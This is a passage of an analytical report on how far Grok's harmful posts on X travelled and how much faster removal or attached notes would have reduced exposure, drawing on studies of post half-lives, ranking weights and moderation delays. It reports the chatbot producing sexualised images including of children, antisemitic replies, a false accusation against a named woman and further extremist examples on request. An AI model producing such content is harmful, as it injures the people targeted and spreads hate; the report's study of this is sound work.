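Technical difficulty is an unlikely explanation. CIR collected 1,641 image requests from a single hour on 7 January and found that more than half used similar or repeated wording, which X could have blocked with a list of phrases. CIR searched for the requests by keyword, so its sample was probably more repetitive than the requests overall. Still, X greatly reduced the number of images within a week of the first restriction, and nothing suggests it needed new technology to do so.

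Understaffing may have contributed. Vergnolle, citing internal documents, writes that Grok's safety team supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025. X's interest in traffic may have mattered too. According to Conger and colleagues, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier didn't mention the images, and no public evidence shows that X delayed the restrictions to keep the traffic.

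When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI treated the posts as its own fault and stopped them within about a day. The following January, X at first blamed its users for the images, and the feature stayed open to everyone for most of another week. Faster detection is of limited use when the operator already knows what its chatbot is posting and has not decided to stop it.

### How long did the images stay online?

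On 15 January CCDH checked the sexualised images of children in its sample and found that 29% (about 29 of 101) were still accessible on X, according to Engadget. Grok had posted all of them by 8 January, so they had been up for at least a week, and the oldest for more than two. Scaled up, that is roughly 6,800 such images still online. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere between about 20% and 38%.

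The other 71% were gone by 15 January, but CCDH's check can't show whether X removed them after an hour or after ten days. Even where a post had disappeared, the image often remained available to anyone with its direct web address. The removal rate for images of adults is unknown, but it was presumably lower, since platforms usually give images of children the highest priority.

### Nobody has published the number of views

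All these figures count what Grok posted, not what people saw. They also omit what users made privately in Grok's app and on its website, which X's restrictions did not cover.

The closest thing to audience data is Bier's announcement, which concerned engagement across the whole of X. AI Forensics observes that Grok's images were one click away from more than 500 million users, which describes the size of the platform rather than how many people saw the images. X could add up the view counts on the posts, but outsiders would have to collect them post by post before the images disappeared. CIR could gather only short snapshots because of limits on access to X's data. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, says X blocked its research into AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

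## How quickly does a public post gather its audience, and what makes some spread further?

X has not published view counts for Grok's sexualised images, so an estimate of their audience has to start from how ordinary posts gather impressions. Researchers have measured this for people's posts and, to some extent, for Grok's everyday replies, but there are hardly any figures for its harmful replies.

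### The first minutes and the first day

On 6 January 2023, Pfeffer and colleagues collected every tweet, excluding retweets, sent during ten separate seconds. They checked the tweets' view counts 99 times over about half an hour. On average, views arrived fastest 72 seconds after posting, and the rate then dropped steeply. This average weights every tweet equally, so it describes an ordinary tweet and may not hold for the rare one with a huge audience.

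Half an hour was too short to measure a tweet's half-life, so the team tracked a second set of tweets for 11 hours and checked them again at 24. The median half-life in this set was about 80 minutes. The mean was 132 minutes because some tweets took much longer, and just under 4% still hadn't reached half of their 24-hour total after 11 hours.

The term half-life comes from radioactivity, where half of the remaining atoms decay in each further period. Tweets behave differently. Their impressions come faster at the start and then tail off more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the tweet's age, so the running total follows a logarithmic curve. One such curve passes through the measured half-life at 80 minutes and reaches the full day's total at 24 hours:

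share of the day's impressions after t minutes = ln(1 + 0.2t) ÷ ln(289)

The illustrative curve puts 28% of a post's first-day impressions in the first 20 minutes, 76% in the first six hours and 88% in the first 12. Exponential decay with the same half-life would give 16% after 20 minutes and 96% after six hours. The measurements support the curve's shape. The typical tweet's view count grew 3.75-fold between 20 minutes and 24 hours, so it had about 27% of its first-day impressions at 20 minutes.

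Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that about 95% of tweets get no relevant number of impressions after the first day, but in their detailed counts about one tweet in three still added more than a tenth to its audience between the first day and the third. Over that period, 30% of tweets gained nothing, 36% gained up to a tenth, 29% gained between a tenth and a half, and 5.5% gained more than half.

Twitter has since become X and changed its software. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the recommendation code that X released in September 2025. They found a fixed rule that drops posts older than 48 hours from the ranking for the For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from elsewhere. Older posts can still get impressions, for instance through a link or on the author's profile. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate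 Faster?*, studied posts about the 2024 US election and found that the busiest hour for replies came on average 1.7 hours after posting. Both findings are consistent with a short life for most posts, but neither provides a new half-life for impressions.

Attention lasts much longer on YouTube than on Twitter. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Advantage?*, tracked political videos from 2017 that people had also shared on Twitter. Among videos about abortion, three quarters of the left-leaning ones reached half of their views within three days, and three quarters of the right-leaning ones did so within nine. Part of the contrast with Twitter comes from the method, because the YouTube study used the total after 120 days instead of 24 hours, and a later end point gives a longer half-life.

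Lee and colleagues also counted the tweets that mentioned each abortion video. Three quarters of the left-leaning videos had collected half of their tweets within two days, while the same share of right-leaning ones took five. So people can keep posting new tweets about a subject for days, even though each tweet fades within hours.

Marketers often repeat tables of post half-lives for all the major platforms. These tables come from a consultant's compilation and shouldn't be mixed with measurements like the ones above.

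### Why a few posts take most of the impressions

Audience size varies enormously between posts. Li and Gao analysed 40 million election posts on X from May to November 2024. The median post had 17 impressions, but the mean was 2,108 because a few posts had very large audiences. In a subset of 18,884 original posts that linked to news sites of known reputation, the top tenth received 98.1% of all impressions. This subset isn't typical of X, since major news outlets probably account for many of its biggest posts, but the gap between the median and the mean shows that audiences were also very uneven across the whole collection.

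This is partly because most posts go no further than their first audience. A cascade is a post together with all the reposts, replies and quotes that follow from it. In Lee and colleagues' data, more than 91% of cascades about political videos were a single tweet that nobody passed on or answered. Cascades of five or more tweets were rare but contained between 44% and 48% of all the tweets, and a few had more than 1,000 each.

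X's ranking can widen these differences. When a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, according to Bekavac and Mayer, and drops those that are too old or that the user has already seen. A model then estimates how likely the user is to like, repost, reply to or otherwise react to each remaining post. Each post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and posts with high scores appear near the top. The model's inputs include past engagement, so a post that does well early may reach more people, who then add more reactions.

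The weights X published in 2023 gave a reply 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. For example, if a user has a 10% chance of liking a friendly post and a 1% chance of replying to it, the post scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5, or 0.185. A provocative post that the user has a 2% chance of liking and a 5% chance of replying to scores 0.685, more than three times as much. The score would be the same even if every likely reply were a complaint. According to Li and Gao, the weights X published in August 2026 cut a reply to 5 points and gave a quote the same value.

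The 2025 code also lets X penalize posts that users are likely to report, by giving the chance of a report a large negative weight. But Bekavac and Mayer found only placeholder values of zero for the weights in that release, so they couldn't tell what the running system rewarded. It is therefore unknown whether an offensive chatbot reply gained more from arguments than it lost from likely reports.

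### Does the ranking favour harmful posts?

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased users' engagement.

The evidence is mixed on which kinds of post benefit from ranking. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment by Milli and colleagues that compared ranked and chronological feeds for the same users. The ranked feeds contained more emotional posts and more posts that disparaged an opposing group, though users didn't necessarily prefer them. Twitter's earlier experiment on about two million users found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified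 extreme groups. These studies give some reason to expect that a chatbot's hateful reply would do well in a ranked feed, but they can't confirm it because they all concern posts by people.

Results also differ for unreliable news. An observational study cited by Bekavac and Mayer found that X's algorithm amplified low-credibility content. In Li and Gao's data, however, posts linking to low-credibility sites averaged only a third as many impressions as posts linking to mainstream news. Both results can be right, because amplification compares a post's audience with the one it would have had without the ranking, while total impressions also depend on who posted it. An established newspaper starts with far more followers than an obscure website.

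Li and Gao argue that X's ranking still gives unreliable posts an undeserved advantage. Among posts with equal total engagement, those with low-credibility links got more reposts and fewer replies. Because X adds up points for each type of predicted reaction, many likely one-click reactions can make up for a lack of likely replies. In simulations, they held posts back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes, which they treat as signs of thought. At the settings they recommend, this reduced low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 5% to 8%. Such a rule might do little against an outrageous chatbot post, since people often express outrage in replies and quotes.

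In the best-known study of what spreads, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) compared true and false news on Twitter and found that false stories travelled faster, farther and more broadly. Li and Gao note that researchers usually attribute this to novelty and stronger emotions. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the retweet cascades by comparing true and false ones of the same size, and most of the differences in shape disappeared. A large cascade tends to be deep and broad whatever it is about. False news therefore seems to produce larger cascades because people are readier to pass it on, not because it spreads in a different way.

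That conclusion applies only partly to chatbots. A false accusation from Grok may resemble the rumours in these studies, but an insult or a sexualised photograph isn't a news story. The conclusion also doesn't mean that any particular false post will spread, since most posts of every kind barely spread.

### When the alarm spreads the post

A harmful reply deep in a conversation may have almost no audience until somebody objects to it. That person can show it to their own followers by quoting it with a comment or posting a screenshot.

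Sharing a Grok reply as a screenshot may help it spread because of how X ranks posts. By default, the ranking code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it is a reply and by 0.75 again if the viewer doesn't follow its author, according to Bekavac and Mayer. If X uses these default values, a Grok reply keeps about 56% of its score for people who don't follow Grok. A screenshot in a new post avoids the reduction for replies, gets its own 48 hours in the feed, and stays up if X deletes the original. The code also includes an alternative ranking model, off by default, that counts a likely screenshot in a post's favour.

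In July 2025, X users kept screenshots of Grok posts that later disappeared, according to Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025). Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *When AI Echoes Hate* reports that X deleted many of the posts only after they had begun to circulate widely, and that the screenshots spread rapidly. Some original posts stayed up after X had begun deleting others, according to The Decoder.

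In one reply, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in a flood. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes the thread as widely viewed and reports that the X account Grok tagged appeared to have no connection with her. Gizmodo's *‘Round Them Up’* reports that the reply drew more attention than any other on X, Bluesky and similar networks. Grok's post was gone by then, but the article reproduced it and several others, so people who had never used X could read them.

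The attention also led other users to draw more extremism out of Grok, according to Gizmodo. One far-right user asked for further examples of Jewish people to blame, and Grok supplied them. People who see a public chatbot produce a hateful post can prompt it for more, whereas people quoting an ordinary hateful post can only spread what its author has already written.

Later waves of attention can also come from people who aren't criticizing the post. Musk, for example, was joining in a joke when he shared the bikini picture that preceded the surge in Grok's images.

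People can keep discussing harmful posts after a chatbot stops making them. Grok stopped posting the replies on 8 July. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate tracked reactions on X and found that disgust peaked on 8 and 9 July, and that fear had become the main reaction by 10 July. It is unknown how many people first saw the replies during those later days.

Users had a reason to complain publicly, because their complaints helped xAI identify the problem and Grok might otherwise have gone on posting for longer. Private reports would have created less exposure, but the company had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day during the "white genocide" failure in May. Users could also describe a post or black out the name of the person it attacks, which would warn others without repeating all of it.

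### How far do Grok's ordinary replies travel?

@GrokSet, a collection of Grok's conversations by Migliarini and colleagues, contains 1.1 million tweets by Grok and the people in those conversations. To compare Grok's posts fairly with people's posts, the researchers left out the post that opened each conversation, because opening posts usually get far more attention than the replies.

| Average per post | People | Grok |
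|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Bookmarks | 2.54 | 2.19 |
| Quotes | 0.55 | 0.68 |

These averages mix quiet conversations with viral ones. When Migliarini and colleagues compared posts within the same conversation, Grok's had 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's. The gap in likes is much smaller than the 29% in the raw averages, partly because this comparison gives less weight to a few very popular posts. The gap in replies remains large, and people seem to read Grok's answer and then carry on talking to each other.

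The one exception is quotes, which Grok's posts received slightly more of than people's did, although the margins of error just overlap. If the difference is real, it matters for harmful posts, because a quote shows a reply to a new audience outside its thread.

The researchers suspect that Grok gets less response because it has a neutral tone and no social identity, while emotion and group loyalty drive much of what spreads online. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the measurements may understate the audience during a failure, when a chatbot insults people and takes sides instead of staying neutral.

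Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies had a median of 44 impressions, more than twice the median of 17 for the 2024 election posts, two thirds of which were also replies. The samples differ in subject and period, so this doesn't prove that Grok has an unusually large audience. But it suggests that a small audience is normal for a post on X and that Grok's replies are not especially obscure.

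Timing may help to explain why so few people see a typical reply. Users ask Grok a median of 5.2 hours after a conversation begins, according to Bobek and colleagues. If the opening post gathers impressions along the curve described earlier, it has about 73% of its first-day total by then, so most people who see it that day do so before Grok replies. Posts that lead people to consult Grok may stay popular for longer than average, so the true share could be lower.

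How soon users ask the chatbot to reply depends on what they want. Requests to verify a claim come a median of six hours after the opening post, and requests for humour come after 16 minutes. At 16 minutes, the opening post has yet to receive about three quarters of its first-day impressions. A fault that appears mainly in jokes could therefore reach more people per reply than one that appears mainly in fact-checks.

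### A harmful reply with 94,000 impressions

A screenshot in the Gizmodo article shows a rare view count for a harmful reply, the 8 July post in which Grok named more Jewish people for the far-right user to blame. About an hour after it was posted, the reply had some 94,000 impressions, 2,300 likes, 286 reposts and 96 replies. It had been seen almost four times as often as the user's request, which had 24,600 impressions.

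That is more than 2,000 times the median for Grok's replies. X's label "1h" can mean anything from one hour to nearly two. If the reply had followed the curve for ordinary tweets, it would have reached about 165,000 to 210,000 impressions in its first day, provided X left it up. This projection is rough, because a post at the centre of a scandal may gather its audience differently.

A journalist chose this reply because it was striking, so it can't be taken as typical of that day's harmful posts. Most of them may have had audiences as small as those of Grok's everyday replies. But the screenshot shows that a single harmful reply can pass 90,000 impressions within two hours, even when it is buried in a thread.

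### Why @GrokSet contains no trace of the July failure

@GrokSet's automatic filter found no identity attacks, even though the collection is large and covers 8 July. This may be partly because X deleted posts. The small sample for July may also have contributed, as Migliarini and colleagues had halved their sampling rate while they tested changes to their software.

The filter could miss abusive replies because it checked for specific kinds of abuse only if a reply's general toxicity score was above 0.90 out of 1. Much of what Grok wrote that day was coded. Gizmodo explains, for instance, that antisemites use the phrase "every damn time" to blame Jews for whatever they are discussing. The phrase contains no slur, so a program that scores openly abusive language could easily miss it.

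The filter also gave each reply only one label. It checked for severe toxicity, obscenity, threats and insults before identity attacks and stopped at the first match, so a reply that was both an insult and an attack on Jews would have been labeled an insult. This probably hid few cases, because three people then read all 366 flagged replies and reported mostly obscene language and casual rudeness.

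The researchers' two models also left out some languages. One was for English and the other for Spanish, Russian, French, Italian, Turkish and Portuguese. Neither was meant to cover Polish, the language of Grok's obscenities about Poland's prime minister, or Hindi and Arabic, which together accounted for nearly 12% of the requests in Bobek and colleagues' sample.

These gaps could produce a count of zero even after a severe failure, as an invented example shows. @GrokSet would contain about 400 conversations from the 16-hour failure, with roughly 900 Grok replies. Suppose 5% of those replies, or 45, were harmful. If X deleted nine in ten before the researchers collected the data, four or five would be left. If the filter detected one in five of these, it would find fewer than one on average, and there would be about a 40% chance of finding none.

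Other researchers can't fill the gap from the published data. To protect users' privacy, Migliarini and colleagues released the posts' ID numbers without their text, along with a program that fetches the text from X. The program can't recover the text of posts that X has deleted.

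## How much exposure does faster removal prevent?

X deleted many of Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025, but nobody outside the company knows how many views the deletions prevented. That depends on how old each reply was when X deleted it and how many people had yet to see it. Researchers have studied the same problem for posts by people, not chatbots, using equations for how one post sets off others, simulated social networks, and counts of real engagement on Facebook. For a delay of about a day, their estimates of what removal prevents range from 13% to 60%. The studies measure slightly different things, but most of the gap seems to come from how the simulation handles time, and the lower figures seem more accurate.

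### How one post sets off others

Some people who see a harmful post reply to it, quote it or write something similar, and their posts set off more posts. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, describe this as a self-exciting process, in which each new post raises the rate at which others appear. The effect fades as the post ages.

The central quantity in the model is the branching factor, the average number of further posts that one post directly sets off. Schneider and Rizoiu write it as n* and compare it to the reproduction number of an infectious disease. If n* is 0.75, a hundred posts set off 75 others, those set off about 56, and so on until the chain dies out, because n* is below 1. Each original post accounts for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, including itself.

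A post stops setting off others once the platform removes it. If that happens after a delay Δ, the post has produced only part of its n* direct reactions. The model calls this smaller number the actual harm, written n*Δ (a single symbol, not n* multiplied by Δ). It also assumes that the platform removes every harmful reaction after the same delay, so n*Δ replaces n* all the way down the chain. The share of harmful posts avoided is then:

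harm reduction = (n* − n*Δ) ÷ (1 − n*Δ)

Schneider and Rizoiu estimated branching factors and half-lives from tweets sent in the second half of 2022. One set contained 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam, which people often use to deny climate change. Its typical branching factor was 0.75, and its typical half-life, the time it takes a post to receive half of its direct reactions, was 7.48 minutes.

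With such a short half-life, there might seem to be nothing left to prevent a day later. But the model gives reactions a long tail. After a time t, the share of direct reactions still to come is:

(30 seconds ÷ (30 seconds + t))^θ

The 30 seconds account for people's reaction time, and θ controls how quickly they forget the post. With a half-life of 7.48 minutes, θ is about 0.25, and about 14% of direct reactions are still to come after 24 hours. Removing posts at that point lowers the branching factor from 0.75 to about 0.65. The harm reduction is therefore about 29% (0.10 ÷ 0.35), and each original post leads to a total of 2.8 posts instead of four.

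The 14% reduction in direct reactions becomes a 29% reduction overall because each prevented reaction would have set off more. Late removal prevents less harm where posts set off fewer others. A second set of tweets used the nationalist hashtag #americafirst or its variant #americansfirst. Their branching factor was 0.44, and removal after 24 hours avoided 13% of the harm. Faster removal helps in both cases. By the same formula, removing the #climatescam posts after one hour would avoid about 47% of the harm.

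The formula counts the original post, which has already appeared, so even instant removal would score only 75% for #climatescam. If we count only the posts the original sets off, removal after 24 hours prevents 39% of them.

The result depends heavily on the platform also removing the harmful reactions. If it removed only the original #climatescam post after 24 hours, the total would fall from four posts to 3.6, a reduction of 10%. The data also don't show which tweets were harmful. Schneider and Rizoiu assumed that harmful posts spread like other posts on the same topic.

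### How long do platforms take?

*Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts with how long removal takes in practice. Large platforms report their moderation decisions to a public European Union database, with the dates of the post and the decision. The team took about 515,000 records from 2024 in which five platforms said they had acted against illegal content. If a post has the same chance of removal every day, the records imply mean delays of about six days on TikTok, a month on Facebook, 87 days on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. The team left out X because its data contained suspicious patterns.

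These averages are rough because the chance of removal isn't the same every day. Platforms catch many posts early and others extremely late. When the researchers fitted their curve to the late removals instead, the estimated median delay on TikTok rose from 4 days to 1,221 days.

The records also omit posts that a platform never removed, and there can be many of these. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Those with the most early engagement were, if anything, the most likely to still be online.

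Most of the delay comes before anyone notifies the platform. Truong and colleagues point out that most platforms report a median of under 24 hours from notification to action, while days or months pass between publication and removal. The two figures don't cover the same posts, so we can't subtract one from the other, but the difference in coverage can't explain such a wide gap. Answering complaints faster would shorten only a small part of the total delay, because finding the posts takes much longer.

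To see how such delays affect exposure, the researchers simulated a network of 10,006 users, with follower links based on real Twitter data. At each step, the simulated users posted something new or reposted a message from their feeds, favouring appealing, popular and recent ones. Each illegal post had a fixed probability of being removed per step, and removal deleted it from every feed at once. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times for each delay and compared the results with 70 runs without removal.

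When the mean delay was under nine hours, removal cut both impressions and reach by about 95% or more. At a mean delay of one day, removal cut them by about 60%. Delays of more than 46 days made removal practically useless.

### What removal prevented on Facebook

Studies of real posts give much lower figures. They measure "prevented dissemination", the share of a post's predicted engagement that its removal avoided (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*). For example, if a post would normally collect 1,000 likes, comments and shares, and the platform removes it at 790, the prevented dissemination is 21%.

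An earlier paper, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023), used much the same measure. It studied Facebook posts from 2,551 US news publishers and influencers, which other researchers had collected around the time of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A program had checked the posts every day, so the team could estimate when each missing post had disappeared. To predict how much engagement it would have received, they used the average growth of surviving posts on the same page, with a separate estimate for viral posts. When they tested the method on 10,000 surviving posts, the predicted totals were within 5% of the real ones.

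During the three weeks before the riot period, 3,843 posts disappeared. The program last recorded them a median of 21 hours after publication, which is short compared with the delays in the European records. But Facebook posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, and the removals prevented only 21% of the engagement the missing posts would have received.

Nearly a week after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts, apparently under a new policy. Removing those that had been up for more than 30 hours prevented only 0.6% of their predicted engagement.

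Only 61 of the 3,843 missing posts were viral, but they had received 45% of the engagement. Removing a viral post prevented an average of 7,289 reactions, comments and shares, compared with 151 for any other post. Viral posts stayed up slightly longer than the others, for a median of 24 hours. Goldstein and colleagues argue that reviewing viral posts sooner would make an outsized difference.

Edelson and colleagues later studied posts from Facebook news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and found that removals prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement. They checked 2.6 million posts every two or six hours in the summer of 2023, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research*. A typical post received half of its engagement in three hours, but 16.5% of engagement came after the first two days.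 Most removed posts were some kind of spam, so the result may not hold for hate speech or abuse.

Both studies could underestimate what moderation achieves. Neither includes posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and Goldstein and colleagues' daily checks missed many posts that Facebook removed within hours. The daily checks could also lead to an overestimate, because a post could stay up for almost a day after the last check that found it, and the method counted any engagement in that time as prevented.

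Better data are hard to get because platforms usually erase removed posts from the data they give researchers. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that 18% to 23% of the posts its researchers checked became inaccessible within weeks. New TikTok videos can take up to 48 hours to enter the platform's research data, so videos that come down before then never appear there.

### Why does the simulation give such high figures?

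A simple calculation shows how far apart the results are. Suppose a post's views decay exponentially with the 80-minute half-life measured on Twitter, and removal times are also exponential, as in the simulation. The average view then comes about 115 minutes after publication, and the share of views that removal prevents is:

1 ÷ (1 + mean removal delay ÷ 115 minutes)

Removal after a mean delay of nine hours prevents about 18% of views, and removal after a mean delay of one day prevents about 7%. The simulation gives 95% and 60% for the same delays.

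Even the 18% comes mostly from the few posts that happen to come down early. With exponentially distributed removal times averaging nine hours, about one post in ten comes down within the first hour. If every post came down at exactly nine hours, removal would prevent less than 1% of views. A platform's mean delay is therefore a poor measure of how much exposure it prevents, and the share of posts it removes in the first hour or two would be a better one.

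Real views tail off more slowly than this calculation assumes, so late removal prevents more of them. With the illustrative logarithmic curve for tweets, which covers their first day, the two figures rise to 27% and 14%. Engagement on Facebook is spread over a longer period. If views follow the same pattern, a similar curve that reaches 50% at three hours and 83.5% at 48 hours gives 44% and 32%.

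Resharing could also raise the figures. If each post leads to 0.75 others on average, as in the #climatescam example, and the platform removes those just as quickly, prevented views rise because some of the later posts never appear. The table shows the results with resharing included.

| Assumption | Views prevented at a mean delay of nine hours | Views prevented at a mean delay of one day |
|---|---|---|
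| Simulation by Truong and colleagues | About 95% | About 60% |
| Exponential decay, half-life of 80 minutes | 18% | 7% |
| Logarithmic curve for tweets | 27% | 14% |
| Longer tail, based on Facebook engagement | 44% | 32% |
| Half-life of 80 minutes, with resharing | 46% | 24% |
| Facebook tail, with resharing | 76% | 65% |

Only the last row comes near the simulation's result, and it needs two generous assumptions. The platform would have to find every quote and copy as fast as it finds the originals. Adding resharing to curves based on X's view counts also risks counting some views twice, because those counts presumably already include people who saw a post through an ordinary repost. Even then, the figure for nine hours falls well short of 95%.

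The simulation's time scale offers a better explanation. Each simulated user's activity per step is based on the number of posts real users make per day, so one step represents about a day. With a mean removal delay of nine hours, 93% of illegal posts disappear within a day, compared with 63% when the mean delay is one day. These figures almost match the simulated reductions in exposure. The simulation seems to treat a post that disappears on its first day as one that hardly anybody saw, but a real post gets most of its views that day.

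A later study, *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026), found a similar weakness in another version of the same simulator, adjusted to match about 820,000 posts and reposts on Italian Twitter about COVID-19 vaccines. The median time between a post and its first repost was about six minutes in the real data and 4.9 hours in the simulation. The researchers say this is because simulated users can't react to each other within the same step. They consider the simulator suitable for studying daily totals over months, but the delay makes it a poor guide to the difference between removing a post after one hour and after nine.

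A study with a finer time scale gives results closer to those of the Facebook studies. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) followed 37 popular false or misleading news articles on Twitter and estimated how many of the users who saw them were likely to believe them. On average, an article had reached 61% of these users within six hours. The researchers then simulated making tweets with the article 75% less likely to appear in people's feeds. This cut exposure among likely believers by at least 60% if it began within an hour, but by no more than 25% if it began after ten hours. Removing the tweets completely would prevent more exposure, perhaps a third more, but still only about a third of the total if removal began after ten hours.

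The evidence suggests that removing a post after about a day prevents roughly 10% to 30% of its exposure. To prevent more than half, a platform has to act much sooner. On the logarithmic curve for tweets, removal at one hour prevents 55% of first-day impressions, and removal at six hours prevents 24%. Truong and colleagues' finding that removal after several weeks prevents almost no exposure is better supported, because every method gives the same result.

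### What carries over to a chatbot's posts?

A chatbot's posts are easier to find than those in all these studies because they share a single, identifiable author. A platform looking for hateful posts by people has to search everything its users write, which amounted to 375 million public tweets on the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied. Once an operator recognises a chatbot's failure, it can list everything the bot has posted since the fault began and hide it all at once, without searching other users' posts.

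The operator still has to recognise the failure, and the posts collect views in the meantime. Suppose a bot posts harmful replies at a steady rate for 16 hours, the length of Grok's failure in July 2025. Based on the logarithmic curve, hiding them all as soon as the bot stops prevents about 24% of their first-day impressions. Waiting another six hours reduces that to about 11%. Most of the prevented impressions would have come from posts made in the last few hours, so an operator that can't hide everything at once should start with the newest posts and any that are spreading quickly.

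By the same curve, deletion at that point would have prevented roughly half of the first-day total for the Grok reply with 94,000 impressions. For most of Grok's replies, deletion would prevent a few dozen views at most.

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) provide the closest comparison for stopping the bot itself. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, they modelled 454 bursts of misleading stories on Twitter around the 2020 US election, using five-minute time steps. In the model, stopping all posting about a story 30 minutes after the burst began reduced total posts by 94%, while stopping it after four hours reduced them by 56%.

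Those figures don't transfer directly to a chatbot. Election stories spread quickly and then faded, while a broken bot can keep producing harmful posts for as long as it runs. If the bot posts at a steady rate, stopping it after four hours instead of 16 prevents three quarters of the posts.

No one has estimated the branching factor of a chatbot's harmful posts. It could be high, because people who see one can share it and also ask the bot for more. Once the operator stops the bot, those requests no longer produce harmful posts. But people can still post quotes and screenshots from their own accounts, and the operator can't find those copies by listing the bot's posts.

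So hiding the bot's posts resembles removing only the original and leaving the reactions up. In the #climatescam example, this prevented 10% of posts instead of 29%. An operator that also runs the platform, as with Grok and X, could search for copies too, but that search would be as slow as for any other human posts.

When an account disappears, people may also share other posts in place of the ones it would have spread. Verdolotti and colleagues simulated banning users who spread a lot of unreliable content and compared the result with the usual shortcut of deleting those users' posts from the record and counting what was left. For the methods that were best at choosing whom to ban, the shortcut overestimated the benefit, because the remaining users reshared other unreliable posts instead. The finding concerns human accounts over months, but it is a reason to treat simple estimates of prevented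 exposure as upper limits.

Late removal can be worthwhile even if it prevents few views. If most of the sexualised images of children that X removed in January 2026 came down late, the removals probably made little difference to how many people saw the images in their feeds. But they did make the images harder to find and copy later, a benefit that counts of early engagement don't measure.

### The cost of removing posts quickly

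The fastest way to remove harmful posts is to let software delete them without human review. Tonneau and colleagues tested such software on their labelled tweets, using the best available classifier for each language and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Every system either flagged many tweets that weren't hateful or missed much of the hate. The most common mistake was flagging tweets that were crude or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. The systems also failed to distinguish quoting hateful language from using it.

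Hateful tweets are so rare that even a small error rate causes many wrongful removals. They made up 0.29% of the tweets, and about half of them were among the 3.2% that the classifiers scored highest. If a platform automatically deleted that 3.2%, it would delete 3,200 of every 100,000 tweets, of which only about 145 would be hateful. It would delete about 21 other tweets for each hateful one, even though its false-positive rate, the fraction of harmless tweets it wrongly deleted, would be only about 3%.

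Using the software to sort tweets for human reviewers avoids many of these mistakes but prevents less exposure unless the platform hires enough people. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers who started with tweets that looked hateful and were gaining engagement within ten minutes of being posted. With as many moderators as Twitter had reported, the reviewers prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. The researchers estimated that preventing 80% of this engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

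Truong and colleagues warn that the pressure of legal deadlines can also make human decisions worse. They cite a study of comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube pages in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023, which found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal. Legal comments can still break a platform's own rules, and users can delete their own comments, so these figures don't prove that the platforms were wrong to remove them.

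When a platform is unsure whether to remove a post, it can slow the post's spread while someone checks. In simulations by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, making a misleading story 10% less viral after four hours reduced the total number of posts by 45%, compared with 56% for stopping it completely. The effect was large because each prevented post would have led to others. Slowing would have less effect on posts that barely spread.

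Quick removal does less harm when a chatbot is failing. If 5% of its replies are harmful, a classifier that catches half of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would flag 25 harmful replies and about 29 harmless ones in every thousand. That is roughly one wrong flag for each correct one, instead of 21. These error rates come from human tweets and could be quite different for a chatbot. The mistakes also matter less, since deleting a harmless Grok reply deprives a user of an answer but doesn't silence a person.

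An operator could hide every reply from the period of the failure and restore the harmless ones later. Permanently deleting the replies would destroy the evidence outsiders would need to work out how many people saw the harmful ones.

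## Can an attached correction make up for slow removal?

When a platform removes a harmful post late or not at all, it can still attach a correction for later viewers. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Community Notes, X's system for letting users add context to misleading posts. A note roughly halves a post's further reposts, but it cuts total reposts by only about 12% to 21% because most happen before the note appears. The effect on views is even smaller. These figures come from studies of posts in general, most of them presumably written by people, and nobody has measured the effect on a chatbot's replies.

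### How a note gets onto a post

The volunteers who write notes, called contributors, need a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, and they must rate other people's notes before writing their own (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*). Ordinary users can't see a new note until enough contributors have rated it helpful.

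A simple majority isn't enough. From each contributor's past ratings, X's software estimates a viewpoint, then looks for notes that people with opposing viewpoints both like. In simplified form, it explains each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

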